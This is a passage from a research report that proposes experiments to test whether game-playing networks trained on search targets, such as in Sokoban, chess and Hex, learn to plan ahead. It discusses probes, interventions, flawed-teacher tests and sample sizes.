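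This control matters because the strict design limits both kinds of training. A network gains nothing from planning twenty pushes ahead if its labels or rewards depend on only five. If every network made short plans, reward training might therefore still be able to produce long ones. A further pair could use an optimal solver as the teacher and give the partner its full return, which would show what happens when neither signal is limited.

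### Deeper searches make stronger players

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) tested a frozen chess network with different search budgets. Against one opponent, it scored 31.8% with 200 visits per move and 74.8% with 1,600. The search's preferred move also changed as visits increased, and the choice at 600 visits matched the choice at 10,000 in only 72.4% of positions. Teachers with different budgets therefore differ in how often they are right as well as in how much they search.

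A student with a better teacher may plan further ahead simply because it learns everything faster. One remedy is to add errors to the better teacher's labels. If the one-push teacher finds the best move in 70% of positions and the five-push teacher in 90%, replacing 22% of the five-push teacher's labels with wrong moves lowers its accuracy to 70%. The remaining correct labels still depend on later pushes. The added errors should be random, unlike those of a deliberately flawed teacher, so that the student cannot learn them as a rule.

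Random errors also make the labels noisier, which may itself slow learning. Researchers should therefore train students on the original labels too, and track every student throughout training.

More training can also make up for less search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex on boards of various sizes, then tested them with different amounts of search. On the 9-by-9 board, a network trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search. At that rate, a network would need about 34 times as much training computation to play as well with a single-node search as with 64 nodes.

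Jones used 64-node searches throughout training, so the exchange rate doesn't apply directly to search targets. But it does suggest that a student of a shallow search might catch up in strength if it trains for much longer. A dose-response experiment should therefore continue the shallow-search runs long after the deeper-search runs stop. If the shallow-search networks eventually look equally far ahead, within the limit their labels allow, the deeper search only saved training time.

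### Different searches lead to different positions

In self-play, the search also chooses the moves, so a different search leads to different training positions. The Learn and Data versions of MuZero show that these positions can matter as much as the targets. A student trained on a five-push search might learn to plan because it spends more time in half-solved levels, rather than because its labels depend on later pushes.

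In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) separated what an altered search teaches a network from what that search adds during play. They trained AlphaZero agents on 9-by-9 Gomoku and on full-size Go. In some training runs, they used rules to steer the search towards urgent attacking and defensive moves. They then removed the rules and tested the agents with an ordinary 32-simulation search.

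| Training | Urgent defences found in Gomoku | Urgent defences found in Go |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Rules raised the priors of urgent moves | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Rules allowed only urgent moves, when there were any | 26.3% | 33.8% |

When the tests used the strictest rules, every agent found nearly all of the defences. Changing the search therefore had a real but partial effect on the network. In one set of Gomoku networks, the effect was also narrow, as training with the strictest rules raised the defence rate by 17.3 percentage points on familiar kinds of position but by only 1.3 points on new shapes.

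These were weak players, with about 1,300 training games each in Go, and the study measured their behaviour without looking for plans. In Gomoku, they seem to have absorbed patterns rather than learned a general method. In dose-response experiments, researchers therefore have to measure the plans themselves, because changing the search can change a network's moves without giving it any look-ahead.

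Li and colleagues note that the rules could have affected the network through the labels or through the positions. To separate these effects, they propose collecting positions from games with and without the altered search, labeling each collection with both searches, and training a network on each of the four combinations. In Sokoban, the positions would come from one-push and five-push games. A simpler design, used in the matched experiment, has each teacher label the same fixed collection of positions. This removes the difference in positions but, unlike the four combinations, doesn't measure how much that difference matters.

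The reward-trained partners need to play their own games, so they can't see exactly the same positions as the students. Researchers could build the fixed collection from positions the partners visit, but even then, only the comparisons between teachers would be free of this mismatch.

### Small budgets distort the targets

Varying the number of simulations instead of the depth also changes which values the labels can take. With five simulations, a visit share can only be a multiple of 20%, and if there are 18 actions, at least 13 of them receive no visits. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* describes two further problems. A search may find an excellent line on its last simulation, too late to change the visit shares much. The network also receives no useful correction for actions that the search never tries.

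To avoid these problems, the paper trains a version of MuZero on the exact policy $\bar{\pi}$, calculated from the search's values, instead of on visit shares. This version also uses $\bar{\pi}$ within the search and to choose moves. On Ms. Pacman with five simulations per move, it learned faster and reached a higher score than ordinary MuZero, mostly because of the new training target. With about 24 simulations or more, the two versions performed similarly. Comparing ordinary visit targets at 5 and 50 simulations would therefore vary the quality of the targets as well as the amount of search.

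Later methods can work with very few simulations per move. According to *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022), AlphaZero can fail to improve its policy if the search doesn't visit every action at the root. The paper's Gumbel versions of AlphaZero and MuZero sample a few different actions and run more simulations on the better ones. In *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022), a Gumbel agent learned to play the number puzzle 2048 well with only two simulations per move, while a comparable agent without the Gumbel changes could not learn.

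These agents also replace visit shares with targets based on action values, which requires a way to handle actions the search never tried. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes the usual method, which fills in their values from the value network. If that network trains on game results, this remedy for small budgets reopens the leak, especially at the smallest budgets, where most values are filled in. Hamrick and colleagues instead gave unvisited actions a value of zero. This avoids the leak and worked better in their experiments, but they acknowledge that it biases the targets.

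The network may also learn almost nothing from small searches. Braun gave easy chess positions a smaller search budget to save computation. More than a third of the positions received, on average, only about 36% of the usual search. The resulting policies matched those of a deep search fairly well, but the agents were roughly 60 to 100 Elo points weaker than those trained with a fixed budget. Braun suggests that the targets from the smaller searches stayed close to the network's existing policy, so they agreed with the deep search mainly where the network had nothing left to learn.

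If a network trained on small search budgets looks only a short way ahead, the reason could therefore be just that its labels contained little new information. Researchers can check this by measuring how far each teacher's labels depart from its prior. They can avoid small budgets altogether in the Sokoban design, where each teacher examines every line up to its depth limit. The one-push and five-push teachers then both give a value to every available push, and they differ only in search depth.

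## What to measure, and what each account predicts

All of these experiments require researchers to decide whether a trained network looks ahead, and each of the several ways to measure this can be wrong. Most of the measures for Sokoban were developed on reward-trained DRC agents, so they may work better on those agents than on networks trained on search targets. Researchers should look equally hard for plans in every network instead of reusing the probes that worked on DRC.

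### Probes for future actions

If a probe can read an agent's later actions from its activations, the network contains information about those actions. But some agents are easier to predict than others for reasons unrelated to planning. Suppose an agent samples its actions from its policy and takes its preferred action 90% of the time. A predictor that always chooses the preferred action gets five in a row right $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time. If further training makes the agent take its preferred action 98% of the time, the predictor gets five in a row right about 90% of the time, although the agent may plan no better than before. Chung and colleagues avoided this problem by having their agents always take the most likely action. Even then, stronger agents take more direct routes, which are easier to predict.

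Probes on a trained network should therefore be compared with probes on the raw board, on an untrained network and on networks of equal strength, all using the same test positions. Sandmann and colleagues found that probes on both Leela and a random network were less accurate on forgotten puzzles than on solved ones. The probes on Leela may therefore be less accurate on forgotten puzzles partly because the moves are harder to predict.

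The choice of score also matters, because in most Sokoban levels the agent never visits many of the squares. If 85% of the labels are "never", a probe that always predicts "never" is 85% accurate. Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead of accuracy. It rates the probe on each of the five possible labels separately and takes the average, so the same probe would score about 0.18 out of 1.

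A probe can also fail because researchers guessed wrong about how the network stores its plan. Jenner recalls in a LessWrong post with colleagues that the first idea was to probe Leela for future board positions. But a linear probe's result depends on how the labels describe those positions, and nobody knew whether the network would represent one likely future or several.

Even an accurate probe may decode information that has little effect on behaviour. The table compares four of the probes that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on DRC in 2024, with F1 scores out of 100.

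| Information the probe reads | F1 score | Interventions that changed behaviour as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

### Interventions on the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation for the low success rates. They say the earlier probes read the path channels together with other channels that merely correlate with the plan. When they changed the agent's path channels directly, they redirected the agent 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% using the probe.

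The interventions with the highest success rate, 99.7%, changed channels that only pass the next action to the output. They show that researchers can control the agent's next step, which is not evidence of a plan. A better test would change a step far in the future, such as the planned direction of a box on a square it will reach ten pushes later, and then leave the network alone. If the box turns there, and the agent's earlier steps change to make the turn possible, the network is using a plan.

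An intervention also has to be strong enough to have an effect, but not so strong that the agent acts at random. Researchers usually try several strengths and keep the best, which exaggerates the success rate if they choose the strength and report the result on the same game levels. When Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela away from safe play, they avoided this by choosing the strength on half of the puzzles and testing it on the other half.

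Experiments need random interventions as a control, and they need more than a few. In one of Bush and colleagues' tests, five random patterns succeeded 34% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, so another five could have given a very different average.

Interventions can also change behavior simply by damaging the network. This is especially a problem in chess, where most interventions lower the probability of the right move, because disrupting almost any useful information can do that. An intervention is more convincing if it leads to a specific alternative or helps the network. Bush and colleagues also tried writing better plans into their agent in levels it normally fails, and report that the results support their account of how it plans.

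Interventions can also miss information that a network uses. Cruz's probes detected signs of the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no clear effect. The network may not use this information, or may use it in a form spread over too many squares for patching to detect.

### Extra thinking time

Researchers can easily measure the thinking-time gain without knowing how a network stores its plan. They should test several delays, because a longer one isn't always better. For example, DRC's success rate falls slightly when it gets more than 16 extra steps.

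To test whether DRC's gain from extra steps comes from planning and not just from having more time to spread information across the board, researchers could let the network run for several extra steps, then wipe the path channels and leave the rest of its memory alone. If this removes most of the gain but wiping an equal number of other channels does not, the gain probably depends on the plan.

The effects of forced delays are also hard to compare across training methods. Reward-trained agents learn to gain time by walking in loops, so a forced delay adds less to the thinking time they already have. An agent trained to imitate an optimal solver has no wasted steps in its training labels, so it may gain more from a forced delay even if it plans no better. Researchers should record how long each agent takes before its first push when no delay is forced, and compare success rates at equal total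 thinking times.

Feedforward networks cannot show this gain from extra time. The nearest substitute is to read out the preferred move after each layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did with Leela. The network's rating rose only from 993 to 1,082 between layers 5 and 10, and most of the improvement came later. This method shows how the answer develops during a normal pass, but not whether the network could use more time. The middle layers may also contain a good move in a form that the output stage cannot yet decode.

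### The form of the algorithm

MCTS builds a search tree forward from the present position, while the reward-trained DRC extends routes from both ends. If a DRC trained on MCTS visit counts also worked from both ends, it could not have copied that method from MCTS. Building a tree forward would look more like copying but wouldn't prove it, since forward search is also a natural way to solve many problems.

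Researchers could identify the form of search by recording when each square of a route first becomes active. In a forward search, the squares become active in order from the box to the target, while in a bidirectional search the middle squares become active last. Tests on levels with two good routes would show whether the network evaluates both.

These observations are easy to overinterpret in DRC. Its filters pass information to neighbouring squares, so almost any computation will seem to spread outwards from boxes and targets. A more informative test is to block a route and see whether the network drops it and tries another.

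The time a network takes to solve a problem also provides some evidence about its algorithm. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the thinking time DRC needed for a level did not correlate with the number of positions A* examined. This suggests that DRC doesn't search as A* does, although it might run a similar search with a different estimate of the remaining distance.

Researchers should compare the form of look-ahead only between networks with the same design, because Leela's would probably differ from DRC's even if both had trained on the same signal.

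### When plans appear

To find when a plan first appears during training, researchers need a new probe for each saved copy of the network, because the network may change how it stores information. The labels come from each copy's own play, so an early copy that wanders around gives the probe little to predict. The plan may then seem to appear when the agent has only become more predictable.

Interventions reduce this problem. Researchers could date the plan to the first of three successive copies in which interventions on distant steps succeed at least 20 percentage points more often than random interventions. The exact threshold is arbitrary, but they should use the same one for every network.

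Plans may appear earlier in networks trained on search targets because these networks learn almost everything faster, so their earlier appearance doesn't show that the search was necessary. The order of events within one network is more useful. If a student matches most of its teacher's labels long before it has a plan that affects its moves, then it began by absorbing answers and developed look-ahead later.

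### Withholding one tactical pattern

In the LessWrong discussion of the Leela results, p.b. proposed an experiment that changes the training labels. A network learns to predict the best move in each chess position and whether the player can force checkmate. The experimenter chooses one tactical pattern, such as the knight sacrifice on g6, and removes it from the checkmate labels but not from the move labels. After training, the network can play the combination, and the experimenter tests whether it also predicts that the combination forces checkmate.

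According to p.b., a network that relies on patterns should fail because it has never seen this pattern labelled as a checkmate. A network that looks ahead can follow the moves it knows and recognise the final position. The result could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and p.b. expected it to be very low.

Jenner doubted that the result would be so easy to interpret. If the pattern were narrow, he expected the network to generalise from similar checkmates, so a high score would prove little. He was much less sure that it would generalise across a broad pattern such as all back-rank mates, in which a rook or queen traps the king on its home row. He also thought the checkmate output would be more likely to succeed if the two outputs shared more of their computation. If both are simple additions to the same network, the checkmate output can use whatever the network has computed about the moves.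 p.b. replied that look-ahead does not depend on how broad a pattern is.

Researchers could test this disagreement by training several networks, withholding a broader pattern from each one than from the last. The first network's training data would exclude only the exact arrangement on g6 and h4, the second's would also exclude its mirror image and similar arrangements on other files, and the third's would exclude the whole family of checkmates. As the withheld pattern broadens, accuracy on equally long combinations should stay roughly constant if the networks look ahead, but fall if they rely on patterns. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of shared layers would address Jenner's other doubt.

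The experimenter should leave the withheld positions out of the checkmate loss, because labelling them "no checkmate" would teach the network something false. The experimenter must also leave out positions in the middle of the combination, because their labels would reveal most of the answer. The final positions should stay, since a network that looks ahead needs to recognise them.

If most sacrifices in the training data lead to checkmate, the network could also learn the shortcut of predicting checkmate whenever its preferred move is a sacrifice. The test set should include near misses, such as positions in which a bishop can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check. With equal numbers of checkmates and near misses, a network that always predicts checkmate would be right only half the time.

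### A teacher with a known flaw

Leela's errors on the forgotten puzzles came from the network, not its teacher, whose targets nearly always favoured the right move. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 77.5% of these puzzles, the second-to-last layer was closer to the target than the final output was. To test whether students inherit their teachers' errors, researchers need a teacher that makes known mistakes.

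The following test is original to this report. The teacher plays Sokoban using a search with one false rule: after it simulates pushing a box up, it cannot simulate pushing that box left next. The real game allows this turn, and so does the teacher when the left push is the very next move. But if the only route to a target goes up and then left, the search will not find it in advance, so the teacher has no reason to start on it.

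The route in each test level turns left, and in the level's mirror image it turns right. The two versions are equally hard, but the teacher can predict only the right turn. Suppose the teacher chooses the correct first push in 90% of the mirrored levels and 30% of the originals, a gap of 60 percentage points. If a student scores 85% and 40%, its gap is 45 points, so it has inherited three quarters of the teacher's flaw. A reward-trained network should have almost no gap.

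A gap in familiar levels would prove little, since the student trains to match its teacher's labels, right or wrong. The test should therefore use levels unlike those in training, with longer routes or with the turn much further from the box's starting square. There are three likely results:

- **The gap mostly disappears because the student does badly in both versions.** It has probably learned the error only as part of familiar patterns.
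- **The gap remains wherever the route needs the turn.** The student may have a general method of planning that lacks this one step.
- **The student does well in both versions.** It has avoided the teacher's error, perhaps by learning from the labels for immediate pushes that the turn is possible and using this when it looks ahead.

Jenner's doubt about broad patterns applies here too, because a student that does not plan could still learn a general rule against starting such routes. Looking inside the network would help tell the two cases apart. If the student had a strong plan-extension kernel for turning a route from up to right but a weak one for turning it from up to left, the flaw would be part of its planning mechanism.

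Another student could train on both the flawed labels and the real rewards. If this student planned the turn but the student trained only on labels did not, the rewards must have helped shape its plans.

### Predictions

The table assumes two networks with the same design, one trained on search targets and the other on reward. The absorbed-answers account makes predictions only about the search-trained network.

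| Measure | Absorbed-answers account | Search-dependent account | Any-signal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for future actions | Search-trained network does not beat the baselines | Only the search-trained network beats them | Both networks beat them |
| Interventions on distant steps | No new plan in the search-trained network | New plan only in the search-trained network | New plan in both |
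| Thinking-time gain, if recurrent | Little or none in the search-trained network | Only in the search-trained network | In both |
| Form of the algorithm | No plan to classify | Any form, only in the search-trained network | Any form, probably similar in both |
| When plans appear | Never in the search-trained network | Never in the reward-trained network | In both, perhaps later with reward |
| Withheld pattern, search-trained network | Misses the checkmates | Finds them | Finds them |
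| Flawed teacher, search-trained network in new levels | Gap mostly disappears | Gap remains, or the student avoids the error | Gap remains, or the student avoids the error |

The search-dependent and any-signal accounts predict the same results in the last two rows, so only measurements of the reward-trained network can distinguish them. If that network has no plans, that is evidence against the any-signal account, but the other two accounts remain possible until researchers test the search-trained network.

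Some of the other predictions differ less in practice than they do in the table. A network that has absorbed answers may still benefit from extra time, and one that recognises patterns several moves long may beat the probe baselines. Knowing the form of the algorithm also adds little evidence, because a plan of any form in the reward-trained network counts against the search-dependent account. Interventions on distant steps are the best single measure, and probes are most useful for finding where to intervene.

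The search-dependent account is already wrong for DRC on Sokoban, because reward-trained agents make plans. A matched experiment could still show whether training on search targets also produces plans, and whether those plans appear earlier or extend further ahead. To test the account where it is still plausible, researchers need a reward-trained network that nobody has yet examined for planning, such as a small transformer that plays Hex or chess.

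The results may also depend on the type of position. Jenner reports, from informal observation, that the mechanisms found in Leela are much less common in random positions than in the filtered puzzles. Researchers should therefore test ordinary positions separately from difficult tactical ones.

### Sample sizes and fixed predictions

The experiment compares ways of training, so its sample size is the number of separately trained networks. Thousands of test levels cannot make up for having only a few networks. Suppose that a planning score varies between networks with a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$, and that repeated measurements of one network vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$. With $n$ networks and $m$ measurements of each, the standard error of the average is

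$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}}$$

If $\sigma_b$ is 4 points and $\sigma_w$ is 2, measuring five networks once each gives a standard error of 2.0 points. Measuring each of them a thousand times lowers it only to 1.8, while measuring ten networks once each lowers it to 1.4.

Published sample sizes can look larger than they are. Chung and colleagues report results from nine runs for each kind of agent, but the nine runs used only three agents, with three predictors each. Bush and colleagues tested each of their two main interventions on 200 levels, but these were 25 hand-made levels, each in eight orientations.

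The number of levels still matters for small effects. Suppose extra thinking time lets a network solve an additional 7% of the levels but makes it fail 2% that it had solved, for a net gain of 5 points. With 1,000 levels, the 95% margin of error on that gain is about 1.8 points. The margin for the difference between two such networks is about 2.6 points, so a real difference of 2 points could easily go unnoticed. With 10,000 levels, that margin falls to about 0.8 points.

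Before training the networks, researchers should write down their predictions, the layers, probes and test levels they will use, how they will choose the strength of interventions, and which results would count against each account. They should also choose one main measure, because more comparisons mean a higher chance of a false positive. Five measures at three layers give 15 comparisons. If these are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 54%.

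The people who run the tests should not know how each network was trained. They should first try their methods on a separate reward-trained DRC, where they should find plans, and on an untrained one, where they should find none. If either check fails, they need to fix the methods before testing the other networks.
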